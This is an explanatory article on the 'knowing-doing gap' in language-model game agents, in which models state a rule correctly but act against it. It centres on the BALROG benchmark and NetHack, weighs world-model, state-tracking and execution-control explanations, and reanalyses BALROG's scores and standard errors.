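# The knowing-doing gap in language-model game agents

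## The games, the agents that play them, and the meaning of the gap

The knowing-doing gap is a failure in which a language model states the right rule or move, or otherwise shows that it knows it, but acts against that knowledge. The standard example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which food goes bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called rotten food very dangerous when researchers asked. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models on six games, reports this case and a similar one. Models often climbed the stairs out of the first dungeon level soon after the start, which ends the game at once, even though in a separate conversation they correctly described this as fatal.

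Researchers still dispute why this happens. A model might predict the game badly, lose track of its current situation, or know a rule but fail to apply it when picking a move.

The name comes from management research. Pfeffer and Sutton (2000), in *The knowing-doing gap*, asked why companies so often fail to do what their managers know they should do. The two Stanford professors had spent four years comparing more and less successful firms. According to Stanford News Service's *Smart talk, too little action plagues firms, researchers say*, they held that companies suffer more from failing to act on what they know than from ignorance. They blamed empty talk, fear, internal rivalry, bad measurement and mindless reliance on precedent. Little of this diagnosis applies to a program, and Paglieri and colleagues do not cite the book. Researchers began applying the phrase to language models in late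 2024. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, credit it to BALROG and to a study by Ruoss and colleagues from the same year, which had models play simple games such as tic-tac-toe.

### The games

NetHack is a turn-based game from 1987, displayed as a grid of letters and symbols. To win, the player must take one hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then back up and through five very hard final levels to offer it to the hero's god. Players call this ascension. Death is permanent, and the next game starts from nothing in a different dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) packaged the game for AI research, and its test rules forbid reloading a saved position. It puts a typical winning game by an expert at tens of thousands of turns. The first recorded win by a language model,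 described in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026), took 37,140 turns.

NetHack has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and its many rules interact. Küttler and colleagues give the example of a hero crossing water. Wading through it can rust the hero's metal armour and blank their scrolls. Grease prevents the rust and also stops a kraken from seizing and drowning the hero. But if the can of grease is cursed, the grease gets on the hero's hands, and their weapon and rings slip off. Medusa waits on the far side, and her gaze kills at once unless the hero covers their eyes, for instance with a towel.

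Players have written all this down on a wiki and in guides, so a model may well have read it during training. Because the program generates new levels for every game, a guide can explain what a kraken does but not what to do on turn 4,000 of a particular game. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) points out that even with the wiki open, people often need years to win for the first time. The paper introduces MiniHack, a kit for building small tasks out of NetHack's parts. In one of the MiniHack tasks in BALROG, the hero has to cross a river of lava, for example with a wand of cold or a ring of levitation. Other tasks are mazes, fights in corridors and puzzles with boulders.

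Crafter is a simpler survival game in the style of Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes the game, which takes place on a 64 by 64 grid with a new map for each game. The player gathers wood, stone, coal and iron, makes tools from them, and works through a list of 22 achievements that ends with collecting a diamond. Meanwhile food, water and rest run down, and the player dies when health reaches zero. Sleep restores rest but is safe only where monsters cannot attack, so building a shelter first helps the player survive the night.

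Text adventures have no map on the screen. The player types a command such as "open sliding door" and the program answers in prose. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) recommends this form for studying agents that work through language. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents software that generates such games to order, and stresses that the prose omits part of the game's true state, so the player has to remember or infer the rest. In the cooking game that BALROG takes from TextWorld, the opening instructions give the rules in full: the barbecue grills, the stove fries, the oven roasts, and cooking an ingredient the wrong way loses the game.

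Infocom's commercial text adventures from the 1980s are much longer. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) collects 25 of them, including *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the collection, says a game can take a person over 30 hours and hundreds of exact actions.

### One turn of an agent

In this setting, an agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of the game and returns the next action. BALROG uses about the simplest version of this procedure. Before the first move, the model receives the rules and a list of permitted actions, each with a short explanation. It then receives an observation, which in Crafter might list health of 9 out of 9, an empty inventory, a tree three steps to the north-west, and a cow three steps to the west. The model answers "Move West", the game carries out the move, and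 the software sends back a new observation.

The model keeps no record of its own between answers, so the software includes earlier observations and actions before the current observation in the text the model receives. The amount of text the model can take in at once is its context window. Paglieri and colleagues kept the last 16 observations. For NetHack, they kept the game's messages and the descriptions of the surroundings from those earlier turns, but showed the hero's condition and inventory only for the current turn because the text would otherwise have grown too long.

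Many agents also write out some reasoning before they name an action, which researchers call a chain of thought. Schmied and colleagues put the whole turn into a compact notation. At step $t$ the model receives a context

$$c_t = [\,c_t^{in};\ c_t^{out};\ c_t^{\tau_{t-C:t}}\,]$$

where $c_t^{in}$ describes the task, $c_t^{out}$ sets the format of the answer, and the last part lists the most recent $C$ states, actions and rewards. The model returns

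$$z_t = [\,z_t^{CoT};\ a_t\,]$$

that is, a chain of thought followed by an action. A small function $g$ searches this text for the action, so that $a_t = g(z_t)$.

The notation separates the reasoning from the action, so a researcher can score each of them. It also shows how a foolish move in the record of a game may be one the model never chose. When $g$ finds no valid action, the software of Schmied and colleagues plays a random one. BALROG substitutes a default, such as standing still or walking north, and tells the model that its answer was invalid.

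The harness is the software around the model that supplies observations, memory, tools and a way to act. BALROG's harness is thin. Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, built a thicker one, NetPlay, around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. NetPlay divides the level into rooms and corridors and gives the number of steps to each object. Its memory of past events holds 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drops the oldest messages first. The model picks from a list of ready-made skills, which range from pressing a single key to get through a menu to exploring the level or walking to a given spot. The larger skills run until they finish or something happens, such as a new monster coming into view, so one decision can cover many turns. A decision can also trigger actions the model did not select, because NetPlay's walking skills attack any monster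 in the way unless the model has switched that off.

The effect of a harness is clearest when the model stays the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. From the first score alone, readers could easily have blamed the model's understanding of the games for a shortfall that was largely due to memory.

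A harness can also hide parts of the game from the agent. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many NetHack programs not based on language receive menus only in part or not at all. Such a program may open a menu without detecting it, and the key it presses next as a move then selects a menu item instead. To anyone reading the record, the player would seem to be ignoring an obvious menu.

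### What counts as a gap

Schmied and colleagues define the gap as a model's inability to act on what it knows about a task or on the consequences it can describe of its own behaviour. To test for the gap in a game, a researcher needs evidence that the model has the knowledge, a moment when that knowledge applies, and an action that goes against it.

Evidence that an agent knows something can come from a question put outside the game, as with the rotten food, from the agent's own chain of thought, or from inside the model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated what agents in small grid worlds believed about their situation, partly by asking them and partly by reading their internal representations. They found that information about the situation was often more reliable in those representations than in the agents' behaviour. The belief-action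 gap, as they call it, is closely related to the knowing-doing gap. A rule in the prompt is weaker evidence of knowledge, because the model may not have understood it. BALROG's agents, for example, died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it.

Measuring the gap also requires the agent to reach a situation where its knowledge applies. One of Paglieri and colleagues' test questions was whether it is a good idea to use a wand of invisibility on a monster. It is not, because the monster becomes harder to fight. Most of the agents never reached a point where the question mattered, so the researchers marked their behaviour "not applicable". Counting those games as successes would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

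Some bad moves come from a lack of knowledge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the wrong answer about the stairs on the first level, and its agent failed to avoid them in play. This was a serious mistake, but it doesn't show a knowing-doing gap, because the agent's play was consistent with the model's wrong answer.

Luck is harder to separate out because so much in NetHack is random. Rotten food may blind the hero, cause hallucinations, kill, or do no harm. An evaluation should therefore score the decision to eat, given what the agent could see at the time, and not the outcome. Even then, the right score can be unclear, since a starving hero with nothing else to eat may be right to take the risk. Leaving the dungeon by the stairs at the start of the game is a clearer test, because it always ends the game and no emergency justifies it.

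*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term more broadly, for cases in which a model can write down a correct method for solving a problem, even a correct algorithm, but cannot carry it out. This would include a model that describes a sound way to search a maze and then forgets which passages it has tried. That model fails because it loses track of its progress, not because it chooses to act against a rule. The survey's remedy is to have an ordinary program run the algorithm, which suits this kind of failure but would do little for an agent that keeps track of its situation and still climbs the stairs it knows are fatal.

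### General and situated knowledge

To avoid eating a dangerous corpse in NetHack, a player needs both general knowledge of the game (old corpses are dangerous) and situated knowledge, which is knowledge of the current case (this corpse is old). A question asked outside the game tests only the general knowledge.

NetHack does not display a corpse's age, so the player has to remember when the monster died. An agent that sees only its last 16 observations may no longer have the line that recorded the kill. If it then eats the corpse and dies, it knew that old corpses are dangerous but not how old this one was, so it did not act against its own knowledge. I would therefore give less weight to the famous food example than to the stairs example, where the agent sees the current level number on every turn.

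Poker allows a sharper separation because the situation comes down to two numbers. The agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) wrote down their equity (the estimated chance of winning the pot), the pot odds (the price of staying in, relative to the pot), the rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, to raise if it was higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise to call. In 37.8% of the faulty decisions that the paper sorts, the agent misjudged the hand, giving an equity figure more than 0.15 away from the simulated value. In another 33.4%, the numbers were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them. Only this group fits the strict definition of the gap. One agent in it refused to raise because of the hand's "marginal strength", which was not part of the rule it had just written. The remaining 28.8% were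 so close to a threshold that they are weak evidence either way, and a second model produced a different mix of errors.

Most games can't be reduced to two numbers, and in those games an agent may need more than a correct rule and a correct view of the board. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes an agent playing CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Over many games the agent had built up a long text of sound strategic advice, such as joining walls into continuous barriers and sealing any gateway that several of the cat's shortest escape routes share. But it did not turn these principles into moves when it played. To use the advice about gateways, it had to notice that a particular cell on the current board was such a gateway, check what a wall there would do, and prefer that cell to the others. We can tell from the strategy text that the agent had the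 principle, but not whether it ever recognized the cell.

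## Three explanations and what each predicts

An agent that dies from eating an old corpse may have gone wrong in one of three ways. It may not have known that old corpses are harmful, which suggests a weak world model, meaning whatever lets a player predict what an action will do in the game. It may have lost track of the corpse's age, which is a failure of state tracking, or keeping a correct record of the current situation. Or it may have known both the rule and the age and eaten the corpse anyway, because it lacked execution control, the ability to apply the relevant rule at each step and let it decide the action. Each explanation calls for a different repair and makes testable predictions.

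### What an agent needs to know about a corpse

When the hero bites into a corpse, NetHack computes a rottenness score. In the code that NetHack Wiki's *Source:NetHack 3.6.1/src/eat.c* reproduces, the score is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{t_{now} - t_{death}}{d} \right\rfloor + b$$

where $d$ is a random whole number from 10 to 29, and $b$ is 2 for a cursed corpse, −2 for a blessed one and 0 for any other. A score of 6 or more means that the corpse is tainted. It follows that an ordinary corpse is never tainted before it is 60 turns old and always tainted from 174 turns. In between, luck decides: the chance is 35% at 100 turns and 80% at 150. A cursed corpse can be tainted from 40 turns.

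Tainted meat kills the hero in 10 to 19 turns unless the player finds a cure. NetHack Wiki's *Corpse/ko* lists some exceptions to the ageing rule. Lichen and lizard corpses never rot, and a zombie or mummy corpse already counts as 100 turns old when the monster is killed. The game doesn't show the message that the creature died too long ago until the hero has eaten.

A player can avoid tainted meat without the formula by eating only monsters that died less than 40 turns ago and never eating the undead, though this doesn't rule out poisonous species. To follow even this simple rule, an agent must know what old meat does, know when the monster died and what turn it is now, and compare the two turns before it eats.

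| Explanation | What goes wrong with the corpse | Repair to try | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak world model | The agent expects a harmless meal | State the effect of old meat, or let the agent consult a simulator | The agent correctly predicts the poisoning just before it eats |
| Poor state tracking | The agent takes a 150-turn-old corpse for a fresh one | Show the age of every corpse | The agent eats just as many old corpses with their ages on display |
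| Missing execution control | The agent has the rule and the age but does not let them decide | Require a check before every meal, or train the agent on the decision | The deaths stop once the agent has the rule and the age, with no check required |

Under the exact rule, an ordinary corpse becomes dangerous at 60 turns, which makes the food deaths in BALROG look more like a tracking problem. The agents could see only 16 observations, so the record of the kill would be gone well before then unless several of their moves took many turns each.

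Zombie corpses are the opposite case. An agent that has just killed a zombie knows exactly when it died, but if its only rule is that old corpses are dangerous, it will judge this one safe. According to NetHack Wiki's *Sickness*, eating a zombie corpse has roughly a two in five chance of causing food poisoning, even if the hero eats it immediately. To avoid dying this way, the agent needs a better rule rather than a better memory.

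### A weak world model

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, trace the trouble to how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of a text. A world model has a different job, which they write as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

meaning that the next state of the world follows from the current state and the action. Nothing in next-token training forces a model to learn $f$. The paper grants that language models do represent some facts about objects and space internally, but argues that such knowledge stays fragile because the training never requires it to be consistent.

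The evidence comes from FLUX, a game specified entirely in written rules. Conventional game-playing programs trained on a simulator built from those rules won about 79% of their games, against 11% for language models that worked from the text. This difference doesn't isolate bad prediction as the cause, because the trained programs had also practiced the game and received its exact state, while the language models sometimes lost track of the state.

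This explanation has an obvious difficulty, since a knowing-doing gap requires the model to have the knowledge already. Its defenders can answer that a model may be able to recite "old corpses are dangerous" without being able to predict what will happen if the hero eats this corpse now. If they are right, mistakes should cluster where consequences are hard to foresee, as with the zombie, and be rare where consequences are immediate and simple. The deaths on the first staircase don't fit this prediction well, because GPT-4o correctly described the consequence, which follows from a single move.

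### Poor state tracking

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* emphasizes missing state over the other explanations. It cites both the lack of memory between answers and the errors that arise within a single answer as the values of variables change. A model that plays a board game against itself may let pieces appear or vanish between moves, and give a plausible reason for a move that doesn't fit the board. The book notes that transformers, the networks behind these models, were not designed to execute an algorithm step by step.

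*Belief-State Engine* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that language models lack a "sufficient statistic of history", a summary that keeps everything in the past that matters for the next decision. It contrasts this with what it calls the standard interpretation, that the models lack a world model or a calibrated sense of their own uncertainty. For deciding whether to eat an ordinary corpse, the summary needs to contain little more than the turn on which the monster died. An agent with a short log may have lost that number, and an agent with a very long log has to find it again every time it eats.

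*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the best evidence here on whether an agent's knowledge of the situation or its actions fail first. It tested agents on moving objects between rooms, finding routes through locked doors, and running chains of software tools. The agents kept a written record of the situation, which the researchers compared with the true state at every step. Among failed runs near the point where performance collapsed, the record went wrong before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, depending on the task and model. It typically went wrong two steps earlier. In most of the other runs, both failures came at the same step. The action failed first in at most 3% of all these failed runs.

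This result covers only part of the problem, because Song and Cai counted an action as a failure only when it was invalid in the current state, such as going through a locked door. Eating an old corpse in NetHack can be disastrous, but it is a valid move, so it would not have counted as a failure. Their measurements show that agents lose track of the state before they attempt invalid actions, but not how often agents with an accurate record of the state make valid but disastrous choices.

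If tracking is the main cause, failures should increase with the amount the agent has to remember and largely disappear when the screen shows everything relevant. This explanation doesn't fit the staircase well either, since the agent can see which level it is on.

### Missing execution control

The third explanation, execution control, applies when the model has both the rule and the facts available but still acts against the rule. Paglieri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models fail at complex tasks such as building a shelter. A model may fail to retrieve the relevant circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a particular computation. It may also have too little computation available while it answers, because computation is finite in one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next token. They call for research into the causes. Only the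 retrieval failure is specific to execution control, since a shortage of computation could damage prediction and tracking just as easily.

If agents fail because they don't work through the rule when they choose an action, reasoning before acting should help. It helped a great deal in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which tested whether models recognise that a task requires an external tool and then call one. The paper reports the percentage of cases with a correct judgement and a wrong action, minus the percentage with the reverse. On tasks that always required a tool, this difference was 42.58 points for the standard version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. Deciding whether to call a tool is much simpler than most decisions in NetHack, so this result doesn't show that reasoning would close the gap over a whole game.

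Researchers can also test execution by giving the agent a correct plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given human-written plans still completed only 36.4% of their tasks on websites. Bad high-level planning can't explain those failures. But 34% of the actions changed nothing on the page, which the paper interprets as a sign that the agents understood the state poorly. The test therefore doesn't separate failures of execution from failures to track the state.

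### Does a direct question give the answer away?

Another explanation is that the gap is smaller than it seems, because a direct question cues an answer that nothing in play would cue. Paglieri and colleagues mentioned the danger in their question: "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food in NetHack?" In play, an agent may see only that a gnome corpse is on the floor, and it has to think of the corpse's age unprompted.

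The other questions have the same weakness. All five describe something a player should avoid, so a model that objected to everything would have reached the right conclusion every time. The researchers observed that models generally knew to avoid these mistakes, whether or not their explanations were entirely correct. The word "rotten" also covers two different hazards. A careful player can foresee a tainted corpse. But according to NetHack Wiki, most corpses have a separate one in seven chance of turning out rotten even when they are fresh and nothing else is wrong with them, so an agent harmed this way may not have broken any rule it knew.

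This objection weakens the questionnaire as evidence, but it doesn't show that the gap is absent. Even with cues, Gemini 1.5 Flash drew the wrong conclusion on three of the five questions. Some agents also erred when the relevant knowledge was already in their context. BALROG's agents overate despite advice in the prompt, and the poker agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* wrote out the correct rule just before breaking it.

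Direct questions can understate what a model knows as well as overstate it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) asked models about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card, and separately estimated the same facts from the models' internal activity. The internal estimates were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons.

The cued-answer reading is close to the execution-control explanation, since in both the agent has the rule but doesn't use it. They predict different responses to a reminder. If the agent only lacks a cue, a neutral prompt to consider the food's age should prevent nearly all the deaths that occur when the age is available to it. If it lacks control, it will sometimes write down that the corpse is too old and eat it anyway. A fair test would pause the game just before the meal, keep the same text in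 the context window, and ask what each available action would do, without using a word like "rotten".

### How rare lapses add up

An agent can look as if it ignores a rule when in fact it almost always follows it. Suppose it makes a fatal error with probability $p$ on each of $n$ occasions, and the occasions are independent. Its chance of surviving them all is

$$S = (1-p)^n$$

If a single error is fatal, an agent that follows the rule 99% of the time has a 37% chance of surviving 100 occasions to apply it, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Someone who saw only how the games ended might conclude that the agent could not apply the rule at all. Raising its reliability to 99.9% would raise its chance of survival to 90%.

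A complete game is far less forgiving. The first recorded NetHack win by a language model took 37,140 turns. For an even chance of surviving that long,

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{1/37140} \approx 0.0000187$$

or about one fatal lapse in 53,600 turns. Most turns offer no opportunity for a fatal mistake, so the demand on each dangerous decision is lower. If only 500 of those turns were dangerous, for instance, the agent could afford one lapse in about 720 such decisions.

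All this assumes that lapses are equally likely on every occasion and independent of one another, which is doubtful. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, notes that a single failed step can cascade. An agent that has confused two corpses, for example, will probably misjudge both. Errors can also be systematic. The poker agents that misapplied their rule leaned consistently towards caution, and an agent that doesn't know about zombies will make the same mistake with every zombie it meets.

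At the same average lapse rate, more games end well if the lapses are concentrated in some games than if the risk is equal in all of them. Suppose an agent keeps good track and never lapses in half of its games, but is confused and lapses on 2% of occasions in the other half. Its average lapse rate is still 1%, but it survives 100 occasions in 57% of games, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% in every game.

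Song and Cai's results also count against the explanation that independent errors occur at a constant rate. In their object-moving task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. They argue that accumulating errors would produce a more gradual decline. I find this suggestive but not conclusive, because the error rate per step could itself rise quickly as the task grows, and compounding over many steps would make the decline look even steeper. Experiments on long execution test more directly whether the error rate stays constant during a task.

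An agent's ability to recover from mistakes also matters. Alaswad and colleagues use the same kind of formula to argue that the chance of a language model's reasoning staying valid shrinks exponentially with its length. But a game returns a new observation after each move, which gives the agent a chance to notice a mistake. In NetHack, a hero who eats tainted meat has at least ten turns to live, and NetHack Wiki lists prayer among the most reliable cures. An agent that makes this mistake will therefore often die only if it also fails to cure itself in time.

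### Why a failed game cannot separate the causes

Researchers don't use the terms consistently, so "world model" can refer to different faults in different papers. Song and Cai use it for the agent's record of the current situation, although they are measuring state tracking. *SIMMER* (2026), a test of planning, likewise describes state-tracking errors as a failure to update an internal world model.

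The causes also depend on one another. Tracking something out of sight requires predicting how it changes. Corpses on ice, for example, age at half the normal rate, so an agent that doesn't know this will get the age wrong even if it remembers the kill. Execution also depends on memory, because an agent may decide to eat nothing from a certain room and then forget the decision when the text leaves its context window. And an agent that doesn't record when a monster died has failed at execution, though the resulting mistake will later look like poor tracking.

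Okcu and colleagues add the possibility that an agent prefers the wrong outcome. It might understand the risk of food poisoning but care more about ending its hunger. They stress that a wrong belief, a wrong preference and a failure to act on either can all produce similar behaviour but call for different remedies.

One way forward is to compare the agent with a reference policy, a computed way of playing that sees only what the agent sees. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) did this in a simulated import business. Agents ordered stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went, and each week they wrote down what they thought was happening. A score of 0 matched a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 matched the reference policy. Four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week of their start, but their scores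 ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule. No one could have inferred from the final costs alone that the models were about equally good at spotting problems.

This design separates tracking errors from later errors better than a game result does, but some of the later errors can still come from a weak world model. The reference policy uses the exact probabilities that problems will begin and end, while the language models received only a verbal description. A model that correctly reports a blocked port may still place bad orders because it mispredicts how long the blockage will last.

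Supplying the missing pieces one at a time can be misleading. If an agent has lost track of the corpse's age and also never checks before eating, showing it the age will change nothing, which could wrongly suggest that state tracking wasn't part of the problem. Researchers would have to try the repairs together, from the same position in the game, to find out that the agent needed both.

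## BALROG: the study that described the gap in NetHack

In November 2024, Paglieri and colleagues reported a "pronounced" gap between what language models knew and what they did, after testing twelve models on six games and a thirteenth on NetHack alone. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Most of the paper is about how far the agents got. The evidence for the gap fills one paragraph of the results and an appendix with five questions, so it is worth checking how much it can support.

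### Six games, played without reasoning aloud

The six games are NetHack, MiniHack, Crafter, TextWorld, BabyAI and Baba Is AI. In BabyAI, the agent moves around a small grid and follows instructions such as "go to a blue ball, then pick up a grey key". Baba Is AI is a puzzle game in which the rules are made of blocks that the player can push. If the blocks "wall", "is" and "stop" are in a row, walls block the player's way. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of line, they can walk through walls.

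The researchers chose these games partly because they cover a wide range of difficulty. They estimate that a person masters BabyAI in seconds and finishes a task in about 10 turns, while NetHack takes years to master and 10,000 to 100,000 turns to finish.

All the agents played zero-shot, meaning they received instructions but no examples of good play. The researchers had recordings of people playing each game, but a single NetHack recording can take up more than 700,000 tokens, which they judged too expensive to include.

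The models had to answer with their next action and nothing else. This matters for studying the gap because an agent that had to reply "eat" or "north" had no room to recall a rule, check it against the situation, or write itself a note for later. It also meant that the researchers could see what an agent did but not why. The one exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons internally before it answers and played only NetHack for budget reasons.

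| Game | Runs per model | What the score counts | Best result from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 25 on each of 5 tasks | Tasks completed | GPT-4o, 77.6% |
| Baba Is AI | 5 on each of 40 puzzles | Puzzles solved | Llama 3.2 90B, 43.9% |
| TextWorld | 20 on each of 3 games | Share of the maximum score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42.1% |
| Crafter | 10 | Share of the 22 achievements | GPT-4o, 33.1% |
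| MiniHack | 5 on each task | Tasks completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.0% |
| NetHack | 5 | Progression score | o1-preview, 1.57% |

Averaged over the six games, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.64%) and GPT-4o (32.34%) were tied, given standard errors of 1.9 and 1.5 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B followed with 27.88%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21.00%, but this understates how well it played, because Google's filter flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe and the researchers scored that game as zero. Over the other five games it averaged 25.2%.

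The number of runs was small and apparently not the same for every model. The paper reports 25 runs for each BabyAI task. GPT-4o's standard error is consistent with that number, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is consistent with 10 runs per task instead.

The commentary in the appendices also differs from the tables in several places. For TextWorld, the commentary lists GPT-4o first, with more than twice the score of Llama 3.1 70B in second place. In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads, GPT-4o has 39.31%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is also ahead of Llama. That passage may predate the Claude results. For MiniHack, the commentary says that only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved anything, and describes them as equal. In the table, GPT-4o has twice Gemini's score, and all twelve models score above zero. I have followed the tables because the published averages can be recomputed from them.

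BALROG also repeated the games, except TextWorld, with a picture of the current position added to the text. Across these five games, GPT-4o's score fell from 30.9% to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 30.8% to 35.5%. GPT-4o still had all the earlier information and presumably knew as much about the games, yet it played clearly worse. Knowledge of a game was evidently not the only thing limiting these agents, although the result doesn't show which of the other steps went wrong.

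### How the progression score works

NetHack keeps its own score, which rewards actions such as killing monsters, collecting gold and identifying objects. Paglieri and colleagues rejected it because it is a poor measure of how close a player is to winning. People have won with scores ranging from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

They built a replacement from a large set of games played by people. For each game they noted the dungeon levels and experience levels the player reached (experience levels measure the hero's strength) and whether the player won. This gave them, for every level, the share of players reaching it who went on to win. If $p_D(d)$ is that share for dungeon level $d$, and $p_X(x)$ the share for experience level $x$, an agent that got as far as $d$ and $x$ scores

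$$100 \times \max\{\,p_D(d),\ p_X(x)\,\}$$

The researchers fixed the starting point, level 1 on both measures, at 0 and ascension at 100.

o1-preview's score of 1.57% therefore means that, on average, it reached levels from which fewer than 2 in 100 human games ended in a win. The score is not the share of the game the agent completed or an estimate of its own chance of winning. People who reach a deep level usually have the equipment and habits to survive there, but an agent gets the same credit for running down the stairs without them.

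The score also does not measure whether an agent acts on what it knows. It depends only on the highest levels reached, not on how the game ended, so an agent that reaches the third dungeon level and dies from eating bad food scores the same as one that survives there for thousands of turns.

Seven of the thirteen models scored exactly 0 in the text-only runs. Three others, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, scored between 0.35% and 0.37%, each with a standard error equal to the score itself. That coincidence reveals what happened in the individual runs. For $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $m$, the squared standard error is

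$$SE^2 = \frac{\sum x_i^2 - n m^2}{n(n-1)}$$

If the standard error equals the mean ($SE = m$), then the run scores $x_i$ satisfy $\sum x_i^2 = (\sum x_i)^2$. Since no score can be negative, this holds only if at most one run scored above zero. So GPT-4o scored about 1.85% in one run and made no measurable progress in the other four.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best individual run, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4 in the version with pictures. By the same reasoning, that run scored about 2.4%.

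BALROG credits reasoning for o1-preview's notable improvement in NetHack and says the model scored close to three times as high as its nearest rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.58%). But the paper's results table lists Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that answered without reasoning, at 1.16%. Haiku trails o1-preview by 0.41 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4. With five runs per model, the results can't establish that reasoning helped.

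Some of the zeros may have come from agents that left the dungeon by the first staircase, which ends the run before the agent can score. The text-only NetHack results rest on 65 runs, and the paper doesn't say how many ended this way. If most of the zeros were early exits, one avoidable mistake would explain much of the low scores. If few were, the agents were failing at something more basic, such as finding the way down.

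In 2024 the strongest NetHack program still followed explicit rules that people had written by hand. Such a program may have bad rules, but it applies them on every turn.

### Shelters, coins and boulders

The researchers did not test whether the models knew what to do in the other games, so the findings from those games are different in kind from the knowing-doing gap, although they are often mentioned alongside it.

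In Crafter, the better agents could collect wood, make tools, drink water and fight. GPT-4o's score of 33.1% corresponds to about seven of the 22 achievements. The agents did not learn to build shelters against the creatures that attack at night. A model that has read about Minecraft may well know that players build shelters, but the paper doesn't report asking the models about this. The Crafter prompt doesn't mention the danger. It explains how to place a stone and when the hero can sleep, and it lists the achievements, none of which is building a shelter. An agent working down that list had little reason to use stones for walls. Paglieri and colleagues discuss the missing shelters as a failure to discover how the game works, separately from the knowing-doing gap.

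In TextWorld's Coin Collector, the agent has to find a coin in a house of 40 rooms, some of which are distractions. The shortest route takes 20 steps. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Agents returned to rooms they had already searched and missed whole areas of the house.

The researchers point out that an efficient agent would explore the maze much like a depth-first search, which follows one passage to its end, returns to the last junction with an untried exit, and repeats. Any of these models could probably have described the method if asked. But carrying it out requires a record of the rooms visited and the exits tried, and these agents could see only their last 16 observations. Even if an agent walked straight to the coin, its starting point would have dropped out of those observations before it arrived. An agent that took a few wrong turns couldn't have known that it had been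 in a room 17 steps earlier, since it couldn't take notes. Poor state tracking is enough to explain the repeated visits, and the study can't show whether the agents would have searched properly with a full record.

MiniHack's Boxoban puzzles put less strain on memory, because the map that accompanies the text shows the whole puzzle. The player must push four boulders onto four fountains, and a boulder pushed into a corner is stuck there permanently. No model solved a single puzzle. The paper attributes this to poor planning, and the difficulty does seem to lie in foreseeing where a push will lead several moves later. A model can know that boulders get stuck in corners and still not see that a particular push will eventually trap one. In terms of the three explanations, that is a weak world model, or too little computation to use one when the answer has to be a single word.

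The MiniHack quests combined several of these demands. After crossing the river of lava, the hero has to fight through rooms or mazes and kill a powerful monster with a wand of death. No agent completed a quest, and the few successes in MiniHack came from other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 15% amounts to 6 successes in 40 runs.

Agents also had trouble with simple spatial relations. In BabyAI they often failed to put one object next to another. In NetHack and in MiniHack's corridor fights, a player should stand where only one monster can attack at a time, but the agents frequently ended up cornered. The paper doesn't report whether the models could have explained the tactic.

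### Five questions and three grades

For NetHack, the researchers did test knowledge. They asked seven of the models five questions, in conversations separate from the games. The first two were whether eating rotten food has consequences and whether eating too much food does, since a hero who eats too much can choke to death. The third was what happens when the player goes up the stairs on level 1. The last two were whether it is a good idea to use a wand of invisibility on a monster, and whether it is a good idea to pray to an angry god.

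They then graded each model by hand on each question for correctness, conclusion and behaviour. Correctness was whether the answer matched the NetHack wiki. Conclusion was whether the model recognised that a player should avoid the behaviour, even if its explanation was wrong. Behaviour was whether the model's agent did avoid it during the evaluation, or "N/A" if the situation never came up. Partly correct answers received a partial mark.

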